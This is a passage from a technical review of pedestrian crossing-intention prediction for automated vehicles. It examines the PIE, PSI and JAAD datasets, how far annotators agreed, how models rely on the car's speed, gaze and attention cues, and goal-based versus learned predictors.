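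The same person can get opposite labels in PIE and PSI. A woman who waits at the kerb for the car to pass, and means to cross afterwards, wants to cross by PIE's definition but not by PSI's. Jing and colleagues connect this difference to a distinction in philosophy and psychology between intentions about the future, such as a plan to get to the other side, and intentions about what to do now. They criticise earlier datasets for mixing the two, and for giving one judgment per pedestrian even though the intention to step out now can change from moment to moment. But their own annotators seldom recorded such changes, dividing each encounter into only 1.2 segments on average.

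Most other pedestrian datasets have no intention labels. The labels in STIP and TITAN, both from 2020, describe actions. LOKI, from 2021, has intention labels, but they are based on what each person did later, so a model trained on them learns to predict actions.

### How far the onlookers agreed

The agreement figures for PIE look excellent. Rasouli and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, a measure that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. But these figures describe averages of five ratings in the laboratory and ten online. Averages agree better than individual ratings because people's errors partly cancel out. If averages of *k* ratings have a correlation of *R*, a standard formula gives the correlation for single ratings:

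*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

Agreement between individual viewers was about 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.57 among the online workers. A new panel would therefore probably produce averaged labels similar to PIE's, but one online worker's answer only moderately predicted another's. At least 14 of the 15 viewers chose the same point on the scale for only about 17% of the clips.

Agreement is also different from accuracy, because fifteen people who see the same three seconds of video can all make the same mistake. Nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended. Annotators were least certain about people at the kerb or already in the road who were looking at a phone or talking to a companion. Bus stops near crossings also confused them, and would cause the same problem for a car approaching the woman in the earlier example.

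PSI's annotators disagreed more at difficult moments. Jing and colleagues found that more than 30% of cases included a moment when fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one answer. In 58% of the scenes, however, average disagreement stayed below 20%. Drivers evidently form similar views of most pedestrians, even in encounters that could have ended in a collision.

### Wanting to cross and crossing

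PIE also records what each pedestrian did, so its labels can be checked against events.

| Onlookers' judgment | Crossed in front of the car | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Did not want to cross | 2 | 430 |

Only 36% of the people who seemed to want to cross did so in front of the car. The onlookers may still have been right about the other 898, because many of them may have crossed once the car had gone. Even a correct judgment of intention can therefore be a poor predictor of action.

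The bottom row gives more support to goal inference. Onlookers had picked out all but two of the 514 people who crossed in front of the car. Rasouli and colleagues find this reassuring because pedestrians who cross unexpectedly are the dangerous ones. The result suggests that a short video is usually enough to tell which pedestrians the car may need to respond to.

Two crossings among 432 people is a rate of about 1 in 216, which does not show that a car could safely speed past everyone else. In the earlier example, with its illustrative losses, driving on made sense only if the chance of a crossing was below 1 in 1,000. Two cases are too few to establish the true rate, and a sample of 432 is too small to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. Even if none of the 432 had crossed, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1 in 140.

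A car that slowed for everyone who seemed to want to cross would have slowed for 898 people who never stepped in front of it. Some of them may have stayed on the pavement only because the driver kept going.

### Does estimating intention improve the forecast?

Rasouli and colleagues trained a network to estimate PIE's intention labels from half a second of video and the pedestrian's position in the image. It was right 79% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true "yes" cases that it finds, and is low if either is low. Over the whole of PIE, a program that always answered "wants to cross" would be right 77% of the time and also have an F1 score of 0.87. The mix of people in the test portion may differ a little, but the network probably did only slightly better than such a program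 would have.

The researchers then gave the estimated intention to a second network, which forecast the pedestrian's position in the camera image over the next 1.5 seconds. They measured its average squared error in pixels.

| Information given to the forecaster | Squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions only | 636 | |
| Past positions and estimated intention | 611 | 4% |
| Past positions and predicted car speed | 572 | 10% |
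| All three | 559 | 12% |

Estimated intention improved the forecasts less than half as much as a prediction of the car's own speed did. With the predicted speed already included, adding intention reduced the error by only another 2%. The gain is even smaller in terms of distance, as adding intention to past positions reduced the square root of the error from 25.2 to 24.7 pixels.

The test is a poor measure of how much estimating intention helps a car, for two reasons. First, the forecasts are positions in an image, and everything in the image shifts when the car moves, so some of the benefit of knowing the car's speed has nothing to do with where the person walks. Second, the forecasts cover only 1.5 seconds, whereas in the tests by Rehder and colleagues goal inference helped mainly with longer forecasts. When the PIE team replaced its estimates of intention and speed with the onlookers'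 labels and the car's true speed, the error dropped to 473, so better estimates would help. The team did not test the labels without the true speed, so the share of the improvement due to intention is unknown.

Jing and colleagues' model for the PSI dataset uses estimated intention and forecasts paths more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But it also differs from those methods in other ways, and their main results do not include a version without the intention estimate, so it is unclear whether that estimate explains the greater accuracy.

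Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) treated intention and action as two tasks, and their results support the separation because different models did best on each. Models that used images of the pedestrian and the surroundings tended to be better at distinguishing intentions, while a model that relied mainly on movement was best at predicting actions on PIE.

None of the four models tested predicted intention well. The labels fell into three groups, "no crossing intention", "unsure" and "crossing intention", and the best accuracy was 76%. About 75% of the test samples were labeled "crossing intention", so always giving that answer would have been almost as accurate. Balanced accuracy, which gives each group equal weight, was at most 45%, when guessing would score 33%. On PSI, the best model reached 63% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy across "cross" and "not cross" was about the same, when guessing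 would score 50%.

Rasouli and Kotseruba also trained one of the models, PedFormer, on both tasks at once. It got both right on 63% of samples, only the action right on 23%, only the intention right on 11%, and neither right on 3.5%. In seven out of ten of the samples where it got only the intention right, the person wanted to cross and then did. PedFormer correctly predicted the intention but not the crossing, so its intention estimate could have served as a warning in these cases.

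However, the same warning would have gone off for most people near the road. The published breakdown implies that PedFormer correctly classified about 94% of samples in which onlookers thought the person wanted to cross, but only about 31% of those in which they thought the person did not. An engineer could make the car slow down whenever the model predicts that someone wants to cross, but it would then slow for nearly everyone, much as it would under a simple motion limit.

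### Scores that fall as the car speeds up

The most worrying results in the 2024 study concern the car's speed. They are average precision scores, which measure how well a model ranks people who cross above people who don't. The software sorts the samples by predicted chance of crossing, highest first. At each sample where the person did cross, it calculates the share of samples up to that point that were crossings, then averages these shares. A model that put every crossing at the top would score 1, and a random order would score roughly the share of all samples in which the person crossed.

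That share is the chance level, and it varies greatly with speed. Rasouli and Kotseruba give the PIE sample counts needed to calculate it for each speed.

| Car's speed | Chance level | PedFormer's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 79% | 0.95 |
| Up to 5 km/h | 47% | 0.88 |
| 5–10 km/h | 28% | 0.85 |
| 10–20 km/h | 10% | 0.73 |
| 20–30 km/h | 7% | 0.41 |
| Over 30 km/h | 3.6% | 0.16 |

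PedFormer's score fell from 0.95 when the car was stationary to 0.16 above 30 km/h, partly because people rarely cross in front of fast cars, and rare events are harder to pick out of a list. A random ranking would have scored about 0.79 when the car was stationary. Above 30 km/h, PedFormer scored more than four times the chance level, so it had learned something useful about who would cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba attribute the drop to two other factors, which may both contribute: a moving camera distorts the apparent movement of pedestrians, and pedestrians who have to negotiate with a moving car are more uncertain.

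The low score still matters for a car that has to act on the forecasts. Above 30 km/h, most of the people the model ranked as likely to cross did not cross, so a car that braked for all of them would often brake needlessly. The evidence about fast cars is also very limited, with only 25 samples of people crossing. PIE supplies about six overlapping samples for each person who crosses, so these may come from as few as four people.

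### The driver's brake pedal as a clue

In PIE, the car's speed is strongly linked to whether a pedestrian crosses, which gives a network an easy way to score well. For example, a human driver sees a woman at a crossing and brakes to let her go, and she crosses a second or two later. The recorded speed reflects the driver's decision, so a network can learn that people cross when the car slows down without learning anything from the woman herself.

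In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave a model only the car's speed. On PIE, it had an F1 score of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers also examined five full networks, which had the pedestrian's position, pose and surroundings as well as the car's speed. Three of the five have lower published scores on both measures. The researchers conclude that the speed-only model appears to learn the driver's behavior rather than the pedestrian's.

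Outside the training data, PIE had only 17 cases of people crossing while the car was accelerating, when the driver's behaviour suggests that they won't cross. The five networks recognised between 2 and 7 of them. Of 28 people who crossed while the car had a green light, the networks recognised between 6 and 13. The samples are small, but all five networks missed more than half of the crossings in both groups, and a warning would be most useful in these situations.

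The link between a car's speed and a pedestrian's crossing is only partly misleading. Braking can prompt a pedestrian to cross, and a red light can stop the car and let pedestrians cross at the same moment. Both links would still hold if software drove the car, but the car's speed would no longer reflect a human driver's judgment about whether to brake for the pedestrian. Recordings of human driving mix these influences, and a high score does not show which of them a network has used.

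Relying on the shortcut could make an automated car's reasoning circular. If the car keeps its speed, the predictor infers from the steady speed that nobody is about to cross, so the planner does not slow the car down. The predictor would be most confident that nobody was about to cross when the car was failing to slow down as it should.

Azarmi and colleagues replaced the car's speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changed. This did not improve the networks' scores, but it made the networks less sensitive to the driver's behaviour. In cases where the car slowed for someone who crossed, replacing its speeds with those of cars that had not slowed reduced AUC by 12.8%. With the new measure, the equivalent swap reduced it by 6.9%. Some sensitivity was bound to remain, since the distance shrinks more slowly when the driver brakes.

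Newer systems also depend on the car's speed. In *TrajFusionNet+*, Landry and Akhloufi (2026) removed speed from a model that also uses predicted trajectories, camera images and a map of how the pedestrian relates to nearby people and vehicles. Recall on PIE fell from 0.88 to 0.76, meaning the model missed 24% of crossings instead of 12%.

*GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) adapts a general-purpose model of images and language to predict pedestrian crossings two to four seconds ahead. Researchers might expect such a model to use more than the car's speed. The model receives eight video frames in a single image, with a red box around the pedestrian, and a prompt listing seven cues to check: the person's head and gaze, whether they are waiting, how they are moving, the crossing place, the traffic light, what other people are doing, and the car's speed. It answers yes or no, and the forecast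 is the probability it assigns to "yes".

Predicting four seconds ahead, the model scored an F1 of 0.55 with all seven cues in the prompt, 0.56 with speed alone, and 0.38 with every cue except speed. Its AUC was slightly higher with all seven cues than with speed alone (0.78 against 0.75), so the other six may have improved the ranking a little. Vinkestijn and You trained each version once, and differences this small could come from chance.

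Their comparison also favours speed because the model saw the same pictures in every version, including the person's head and the traffic light. Deleting the sentence about the light removed only a hint about where to look, whereas deleting the sentence about speed removed the measurement itself. The result shows that the car's speed is highly informative in PIE, but not that a pedestrian's behaviour carries little information about what she will do.

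### From Toronto to other cities

A network that has learned habits of Toronto drivers, or features of particular Toronto junctions, should do worse elsewhere. Vinkestijn and You trained their own system and five earlier ones on PIE, then tested them on JAAD without further training. They adjusted only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" and the balance between the two parts of their own system. JAAD has no speed measurements, so they estimated the car's speed from the video.

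On JAAD, the earlier systems fell to around chance or below at three and four seconds. TrEP, which uses only the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed, scored an AUC of 0.44 at three seconds and 0.47 at four, compared with 0.87 and 0.83 on PIE. The estimated speeds probably don't explain the gap, because TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated and measured speeds.

TrEP's AUC of 0.83 on PIE was already slightly suspicious. Four seconds before the event, 38% of pedestrians who would cross were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of those who would not, which is too small a difference to explain that AUC. TrEP could also detect who was standing still, which separated the two groups better, but the car's speed seems likely to explain much of the remaining performance.

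The image-and-language part of GLANCE-LT held up better on its own, with AUCs of 0.57 at three seconds and 0.63 at four. Vinkestijn and You take this as a sign that it generalises. The evidence is weak, because JAAD provided only 59 test samples at four seconds, of which about 20 showed people who crossed. With so few samples, a model guessing at random would often score 0.08 above or below 0.5, so the 0.63 is encouraging but could be due to luck.

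The failure barely shows in F1 scores. About 34% of the JAAD samples at four seconds were of people who crossed, so a program that predicted a crossing every time would have an F1 score of 0.51. One version of an earlier system, TAMformer, scored 0.50 on JAAD with an AUC of 0.27, meaning it tended to rate people who didn't cross as more likely to cross than people who did. Judged by F1 alone, it would have been one of the better systems.

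Landry and Akhloufi used a less demanding test, training models on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed, and scoring them on each dataset separately. Their own model's F1 score on PIE was 0.77, compared with 0.87 when they trained it on PIE alone with speed included. Training it on PIE alone without speed gave 0.81, so just over half of the loss came from removing speed and the rest from training on both datasets. In the same test, an older model predicted that everyone in JAAD would cross, and was right 20% of the time.

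This test suggests that training a separate model for each dataset, as researchers usually do, produces higher scores than a single model in a fleet of cars would achieve. It does not show how a model would perform in a city outside its training data, because both datasets were used in training.

### The best scores of 2026

Most researchers predict crossings one to two seconds ahead, from about half a second of video. On PIE, the most popular test, Landry and Akhloufi report 93% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.87 for TrajFusionNet+. This matches PedFormer's result from 2023, so the top score in their comparison has not improved in three years. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 92% accuracy for a system called ADAPT.

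Longer forecasts are less accurate. Vinkestijn and You combined their language model with TrEP and got an F1 score of 0.73 when predicting three seconds ahead and 0.66 at four seconds, better than either model achieved alone. A program that always predicted a crossing would score about 0.43 at four seconds.

Some general-purpose models can attempt the task without being trained on it. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Seeing Beyond Frames*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro short clips from JAAD, with boxes around the pedestrians and a description of the car's motion. When it predicted a crossing, it was right 96% of the time, but it missed about a third of the people who crossed. Its overall accuracy was 73%. These figures imply that roughly four in five of the test pedestrians crossed, so always predicting a crossing would have been right more often. Newer models may well do better.

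| System | Test | Time ahead | F1 | Crossings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE | 1–2 s | 0.87 | 88% |
| ADAPT | PIE | 1–2 s | 0.83 | 81% |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | PIE | 3 s | 0.73 | Not given |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | PIE | 4 s | 0.66 | Not given |
| ADAPT | JAAD, all pedestrians | 1–2 s | 0.76 | 78% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | JAAD, all pedestrians | 1–2 s | 0.73 | 82% |
| ADAPT | JAAD, pedestrians with behaviour labels | 1–2 s | 0.83 | 92% |
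| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no special training | JAAD, pedestrians with behaviour labels | 1 s | 0.80 | 69% |

Every system in the table predicts an action, even though the titles of several of these papers mention "intention". Landry and Akhloufi train their system to predict whether the person will cross, and it doesn't represent what the person wants. Rahman and colleagues do the same. Vinkestijn and You say that long forecasts require inferring a pedestrian's plans, and they prompt their model to look for signs of planning, but its only output is whether the person will cross. The best scores therefore come from learned predictors, which shows that such predictors can do well on these tests without an explicit intention model. The scores don't show whether adding one would help.

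They also give little indication of whether a car could rely on the predictions. TrajFusionNet+ misses 12% of crossings on PIE, and its published scores imply that between 4% and 5% of its predictions that someone will not cross are wrong. The street example required fewer than 1 error in 1,000. Engineers could lower the probability at which the car treats someone as a likely crosser, which would catch more crossings but also cause more needless braking. Accuracy and F1 measure performance at a single cut-off, usually 50%, and a car would need a far lower one. They also do not show whether a stated probability of 1% can be trusted.

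A car makes a new prediction many times a second, and these predictions need to be steady, but Rasouli and Kotseruba found that they often were not. When they averaged PedFormer's results over each pedestrian's samples, its accuracy at predicting actions on PIE was 91%. When they gave the model credit for a pedestrian only if it was right on every sample, accuracy fell to 80%. Those samples spanned only about two seconds, so a car that followed each new prediction might brake, release the brake and brake again for the same person.

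The standard forecast of one to two seconds also leaves a moving car little time to stop. Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Of the 40 papers they reviewed, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and only seven reached four seconds. They point to the self-driving test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict the crash until 1.2 seconds before it.

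The tests also leave out some of the hardest parts of the task. They supply boxes around the pedestrians, so a model never has to detect a person in the dark or behind a van. They also choose each sample by counting back from a known event. For someone who crosses, the event is the first step into the road. For someone who does not cross in front of the car, it is the last frame in which they are visible. People in the second group may therefore tend to be near the edge of the picture as the car passes, which could give a network another cue unrelated to intention. On the road, there is no known event to count back from, and the system has to predict continuously whether someone will cross in the next two seconds.

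In most PIE crossings, the car that filmed the pedestrian posed no danger to them. In 63% of the crossing samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba used for testing, the car was already stationary, and in only 8% was it going faster than 20 km/h. A model can therefore get most of its score by recognising that people walk in front of stopped cars. It could miss every crossing in front of a car going faster than 20 km/h and still detect more than 90% of crossings.

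## Whether knowing where a person is looking helps

Suppose two women both want to cross the road, but one is watching the traffic and the other is reading her phone. Even a perfect model of intention would produce the same output for both, whereas a car that also estimates attention can treat them differently.

| | Has noticed the car | Has not noticed the car |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to cross | She will probably wait for a gap. Ease off and be ready to let her go first. | She may step out at any moment. Brake early and be ready to stop. |
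| Does not want to cross | She will probably stay where she is. Pass at a speed that suits the street. | She may still stray into the road, for example to look for her bus. Slow a little or move over. |

Whether a person has noticed the car matters most if they want to cross. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman who wants to cross steps in front of the car 60% of the time if she hasn't noticed it and 5% of the time if she has. Someone who doesn't want to cross does so at most 1% of the time. If half the people at the kerb want to cross, and half of each group have noticed the car, then the risk that she steps out is about 33% given only that she wants to cross, about 31% given only that she hasn't noticed the car, and 60% given both. Even 5% is far above the 1 in 1,000 risk at which driving on made sense in the earlier example, so on these figures her attention affects how hard the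 car should brake more than whether it should slow down.

### A switch between walking and stopping

*Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) used a pedestrian's attention to help predict where they would be one second later. Earlier models that accounted for a person's surroundings treated the person as fully aware of them.

Their model allows two kinds of movement. A standing person has zero velocity, and a walking person moves at a personal speed that the software estimates while tracking them. Sixteen times a second, the person may switch from one to the other. If the chance of switching is fixed, the software can detect a stop only after the person has begun to slow down. Kooij and colleagues made the chance depend on three hidden yes-or-no variables:

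P(walking or standing now | walking or standing before, seen the car, risk of collision, at the kerb)

The software estimates whether the pedestrian has seen the car by running eight classifiers on the image of the head, each trained to recognise a different facing direction. In the training data, a person counted as seeing the car whenever their head pointed within 45 degrees of the camera. Once the person has seen the car, the variable stays at "yes" for the rest of the encounter. To estimate the risk of collision, the software calculates how close the car and pedestrian would come if both kept their current velocities. For the third variable, it compares the pedestrian's distance to the kerb with the distance at which people in the training data stopped.

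The software updates the probability of each variable with every new image, then runs the model forward 16 steps. It can therefore forecast a stop, and where it will happen, while the person is still walking at full speed. It also uses a person's movement to infer what he has seen, so if a man nears the kerb without slowing, the probability that he has seen the car falls.

Kooij and colleagues tested the model on 58 recordings of four men at eight locations. They told the drivers and pedestrians what to do, and nobody was in danger. Every man intended to cross, so the experiment covers only the top row of the table above.

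The scores below are for the recordings with a risk of collision. Each is the average logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the man's true position one second later. Higher is better, and a gain of 0.7 means about twice the density.

| What the man did | No hidden variables | Seen the car | Risk | Seen and risk | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the car and stopped | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.33 |
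| Did not see it and crossed | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.59 | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| Saw it and crossed anyway | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.90 |

For men who saw the car and stopped, the full model assigned about two and a half times as much probability density to the true position as the model without hidden variables did. Its average error was up to 39 centimetres smaller, and Kooij and colleagues note that a difference of 30 centimetres can determine whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. Modelling only whether the pedestrian had seen the car helped little, as one would expect, because someone who has seen a distant car has no reason to stop.

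It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from awareness. Adding it to collision risk raised the score only from −0.80 to −0.70, and adding the kerb then raised it much more. Kooij and colleagues do not report a version with risk and the kerb but without awareness, which might have done nearly as well as the full model. Awareness was more useful for the men who had not seen the car. The model that used only risk overestimated how likely they were to stop, and adding awareness corrected this.

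But the full model scored worse on those men than the model without hidden variables. Some of the head images were ambiguous, so the software allowed for the possibility that the man had seen the car and would stop. An inattentive person walking into the road is the case that matters most for safety.

The last row, for men who saw the car and crossed anyway, is more worrying. The researchers left these men out of the training data, and the full model gave their true positions less than half the density that the simplest model did. When the researchers replaced the camera's estimates of head direction with hand-labelled ones, the score for men who stopped rose to −0.12, but the score for men who crossed anyway fell to −3.67, about a thirty-fourth of the simplest model's density. With better measurements of attention, the model assigned a higher probability to stopping for anyone who had seen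 the car. Kooij and colleagues regard the low scores as useful because the car could use them to detect unusual behaviour and switch to a simpler model, but it could do so only once the man had failed to slow down.

A pedestrian's head may point towards a car that is hidden behind a van, so later researchers have tried to estimate what the pedestrian can see. Petzold, Wahby and colleagues (2022), in *If you could see me through my eyes*, trained networks to predict the pedestrian's own view over the next few moments. They used 1,000 simulated crossings in which the pedestrian looked left and right on a timer, so the results are weak evidence of how real people direct their attention.

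### How much gaze adds to a forecast

The most direct test of gaze comes from virtual reality, where a headset can track people's eyes. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) had 51 people walk across a simulated shopping street while automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. They trained a network to predict each person's position two seconds ahead from the previous two seconds of movement and the distance to the shuttles, then added more inputs.

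| Information added | Error after two seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 cm | |
| Whether the person is looking at a shuttle | 24.1 cm | +1% |
| Head direction | 23.2 cm | −3% |
| Gaze direction | 23.0 cm | −4% |
| The situation | 22.7 cm | −5% |
| Gaze direction and the situation | 21.9 cm | −8% |

"The situation" covers the shuttle's angle of approach, whether it would give way, whether it had a display for pedestrians, and how many shuttles were coming. Gaze and the situation seem to provide different information, since their benefits nearly add up. But gaze alone improved the forecast by only about a centimetre. Its advantage over head direction was about two millimetres, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gaze helped most when the shuttle came from behind the person's shoulder, at 45 degrees to their path, so they had to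 turn to see it.

The yes-or-no label, which is the closest of these to Kooij's "sees the car" variable, did not help. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the label discards the direction and speed of eye movements, and because people also notice vehicles in their peripheral vision. The result slightly favours learned predictors, because the network did better with the raw direction than with a category that researchers had defined.

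The experiment could not test the case in which attention should matter most, that of a person who walks out without looking. Before crossing, participants waited 5.5 seconds on average and spent 4.4 of them looking at a shuttle, so nearly all of them must have known it was there. A variable for "has noticed the shuttle" would hardly have varied, and one person who didn't look would barely have changed the average error in centimetres.

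### A clue that other clues already contain

Gaze seems to matter more in street recordings. Vinkestijn and You found that four seconds before the event, 73% of the people in PIE who would cross had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who would not. At that range, people crossed in about 27% of their test samples. If the head-turning percentages also hold in those samples, the chance of a crossing rises from 27% to about 42% when the head is turned to the road and falls to about 14% when it is not. Head direction is therefore informative, but a 14% chance of a crossing is far too high for a car to drive past at speed.

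A pedestrian who turns her head toward a car is more likely to want to cross, which calls for more caution, but she is also more likely to have noticed the car, which calls for less. A network trained only to predict whether people cross will combine the evidence for both into a single prediction.

When Vinkestijn and You deleted the head-and-gaze cue from GLANCE-LT's prompt, the F1 score at four seconds stayed at 0.55. But adding that cue to a prompt with no other cues raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.50. Both results make sense if the other cues supply the same information.

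In an invented example, 30 of 100 pedestrians are at a crossing where cars have a red light, and 24 of those 30 cross. Of the other 70, only 3 cross. At the red light, 78% of people turn their heads to the road, and elsewhere 33% do, whether or not they go on to cross. Overall, about 73% of those who cross have turned their heads, compared with 37% of those who don't, the same gap as in PIE. But once a model takes into account whether a pedestrian is at the red light, head turning doesn't help it predict who will cross.

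The deletion was a weak test because the head was still visible in the pictures, and the prompt still included another sentence about how people who plan to cross look at the road. The pictures may also have been too coarse for the cue to matter, because the software shrank each frame to 336 by 336 pixels. A pedestrian 110 pixels tall in PIE's high-definition video would be about 34 pixels tall after shrinking, with a head about five pixels high. The result therefore shows that one line of the prompt was unnecessary, but not what a clear view of the head would add.

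### Eye contact, phones and looking without noticing

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues argue in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) that drivers and pedestrians usually cannot settle who goes first by eye contact. If they did, as people often say, a driverless car would be at a disadvantage. The researchers showed people photographs of a car with a driver inside, taken from different distances and in different light. In representative light, over 90% could not tell where the driver was looking from 15 metres away, or see the driver at all from 30 metres. A car at 25 mph (40 km/h) covers 15 metres in 1.3 seconds. The researchers calculate that at this speed more than 99% of pedestrians would have started to cross before they could see the driver's gaze, so they must decide from the car's movement.

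The result was similar with the virtual shuttles. People waited an average of 4.3 seconds when the shuttle gave way and 6.7 seconds when it didn't. But the average wait was 5.5 seconds whether or not the shuttle displayed a signal of what it would do.

Eye contact can affect both pedestrians and drivers at close range. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), 1,835 people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. More of them held it down while the driver was making eye contact. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a field experiment in which significantly more drivers stopped for a pedestrian who looked them in the eye. The researchers suggest drivers may have taken the look as an order to stop. Both studies concern signals between two people. For the attention column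 of the table, a driverless car has to detect only whether the pedestrian has noticed it, which she can do without seeing anyone inside.

A phone is an obvious sign that a pedestrian may not have noticed an approaching car. Researchers have built systems that recognise phone use from a car's cameras, but Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* that people may hold a phone and still watch the traffic. People may also look away because they have no need to look. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), simulated pedestrians learned by trial and error how to cross. Those penalised for moving fast learned to watch the approaching car, while those that could move fast without penalty looked mostly ahead.

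The opposite mistake is to assume that someone who looked has noticed. Kooij and colleagues' 45-degree rule covers a quarter of the directions a head can face, including many glances at shop windows and friends. They cite an experiment by Hamaoka and colleagues that came closer to measuring awareness. Pedestrians at a crossing wore motion sensors that recorded head turns, and they pressed a button when they recognised an approaching vehicle. However, the experiment reported only how often people turned their heads, so Kooij's team could not use it to determine which head angles meant that a person had seen the car.

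Treating "seen" as permanent makes false detections more harmful. If software wrongly detected a look in 1% of images and accepted every detection, it would have about a two-in-three chance of recording at least one false "seen" over seven seconds at 16 images a second. Kooij's model reduces this risk by weighting each image by its clarity and linking it to the previous one.

### What a camera can make out

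Suppose a car's camera covers 60 degrees and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. A woman 1.7 metres tall standing 30 metres away is about 94 pixels tall in the image. Her head is about 13 pixels high, and the coloured part of her eye, about 12 millimetres across, is less than one pixel wide. Even at twice the resolution, it would be little more than one pixel wide. At that distance the car may be able to estimate which way her head is facing, but not where her eyes are pointing.

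Belkada and colleagues' results fit this. They compared networks that judged whether a pedestrian in JAAD was looking at the camera. One network received only the positions of 17 points on the body, such as the ears, nose and shoulders, and another received a close-up of the eyes. The scores are average precision on a test where half the people were looking, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Pedestrian's height in the image | Body points | Close-up of the eyes |
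|---|---|---|
| Over 240 pixels | 88% | 74% |
| 160–240 pixels | 89% | 79% |
| 110–160 pixels | 87% | 81% |
| Under 110 pixels | 79% | 75% |

The body points did better even for the nearest people, who may still be several metres away. They also transferred well to new places. The same network, trained only on JAAD, scored 84% on PIE, whereas several systems for predicting crossings did no better than chance when researchers trained them on one of those datasets and tested them on the other. In *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026), researchers drew separate boxes around pedestrians' faces, because the head is a stronger cue to attention than the whole body.

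These scores somewhat overstate how well the technology works, because they leave out the roughly one in five JAAD pedestrians that the software failed to find. Body points are also least reliable for people who are distant or partly hidden. Azarmi and colleagues think this is why posture contributed little to their five crossing predictors. Scrambling the posture data lowered the networks' accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 points for scrambling the pedestrian's position.

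The even split between people looking and not looking also affects how often a "looking" verdict is correct. In PIE, people are looking at the camera in only 9% of the instances. At that rate, a detector that is right 85% of the time about both groups would be correct in only 36% of its "looking" verdicts. Among people about to cross, the share who are looking is probably much higher. If it were 73%, about 94% of those verdicts would be correct.

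### Which mistake costs more

If the car wrongly classifies a woman as not having noticed it, it slows down for someone who would have waited, a delay of about ten seconds in the earlier bus-stop example. If it wrongly classifies her as having noticed, it drives less cautiously around the person most likely to walk in front of it.

The invented figures from the start of this section can be used to work out how likely it must be that she has noticed the car before driving on is the better choice. If we generously assume that everyone who has noticed the car waits, and that 60% of those who want to cross and haven't noticed it step out, then with the same losses as in the earlier example, the chance that she hasn't noticed must be below 1 in 600. The chance that she has noticed must therefore be above 99.8%. A detector that is right 94% of the time when it reports "looking" falls far short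 of that, even if everyone who looks also notices.

A detector of this quality can still make a car more cautious. If it detects that a pedestrian's head is bent over a phone, the car can slow down instead of assuming she will stop after a step or two. If the detector is wrong, the trip takes a few seconds longer.

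## Direct comparisons of systems with and without a model of goals

When researchers added an estimate of intention or gaze to an existing predictor, its forecasts usually improved by only a few percent. A more direct test gives two systems the same task and builds a model of people's goals into only one. This can show whether the goal model still helps when there are many recordings to learn from, and whether it helps in situations unlike those recorded. Researchers have run few such tests, mostly with small or old models, and the two most informative ones involve drivers rather than pedestrians.

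### Merging in front of another driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, and a simulated human driver is coming up behind. The robot earns the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of the driver, who has to make room. If it lets the driver pass first, it loses time. The simulated driver was programmed to maximise its own reward for making progress, staying in lane, driving smoothly and keeping away from other cars.

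The researchers compared three kinds of robot. The goal-based robot used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's reward from examples. The "black-box" robot used a neural network to predict the driver's movements from both cars' recent motion and the robot's own plan. Both robots chose their paths with the same planning method. A third, "model-free" robot made no predictions and learned by trial and error which actions worked well.

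The goal-based and black-box robots first learned from examples of the driver alone on the road. After that, the goal-based robot could merge in front of the driver. Its model included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, so it could predict that the driver would slow down, even though the examples never included this. The black-box robot's network had been given no examples of the driver reacting to another car, so it predicted that the driver would keep going, and the robot waited.

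The wrong kind of extra data did not help the black-box robot. Swamy and colleagues gave it examples of the driver near a car moving at constant speed, and in another version let it collect its own, but neither version improved. Because the robot never tried to merge, it never saw a driver make room and had no reason to try. It caught up with the goal-based robot only when the researchers added examples from a robot that already knew the best way to merge, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free robot used far more data still and never came close to the goal-based robot's performance.

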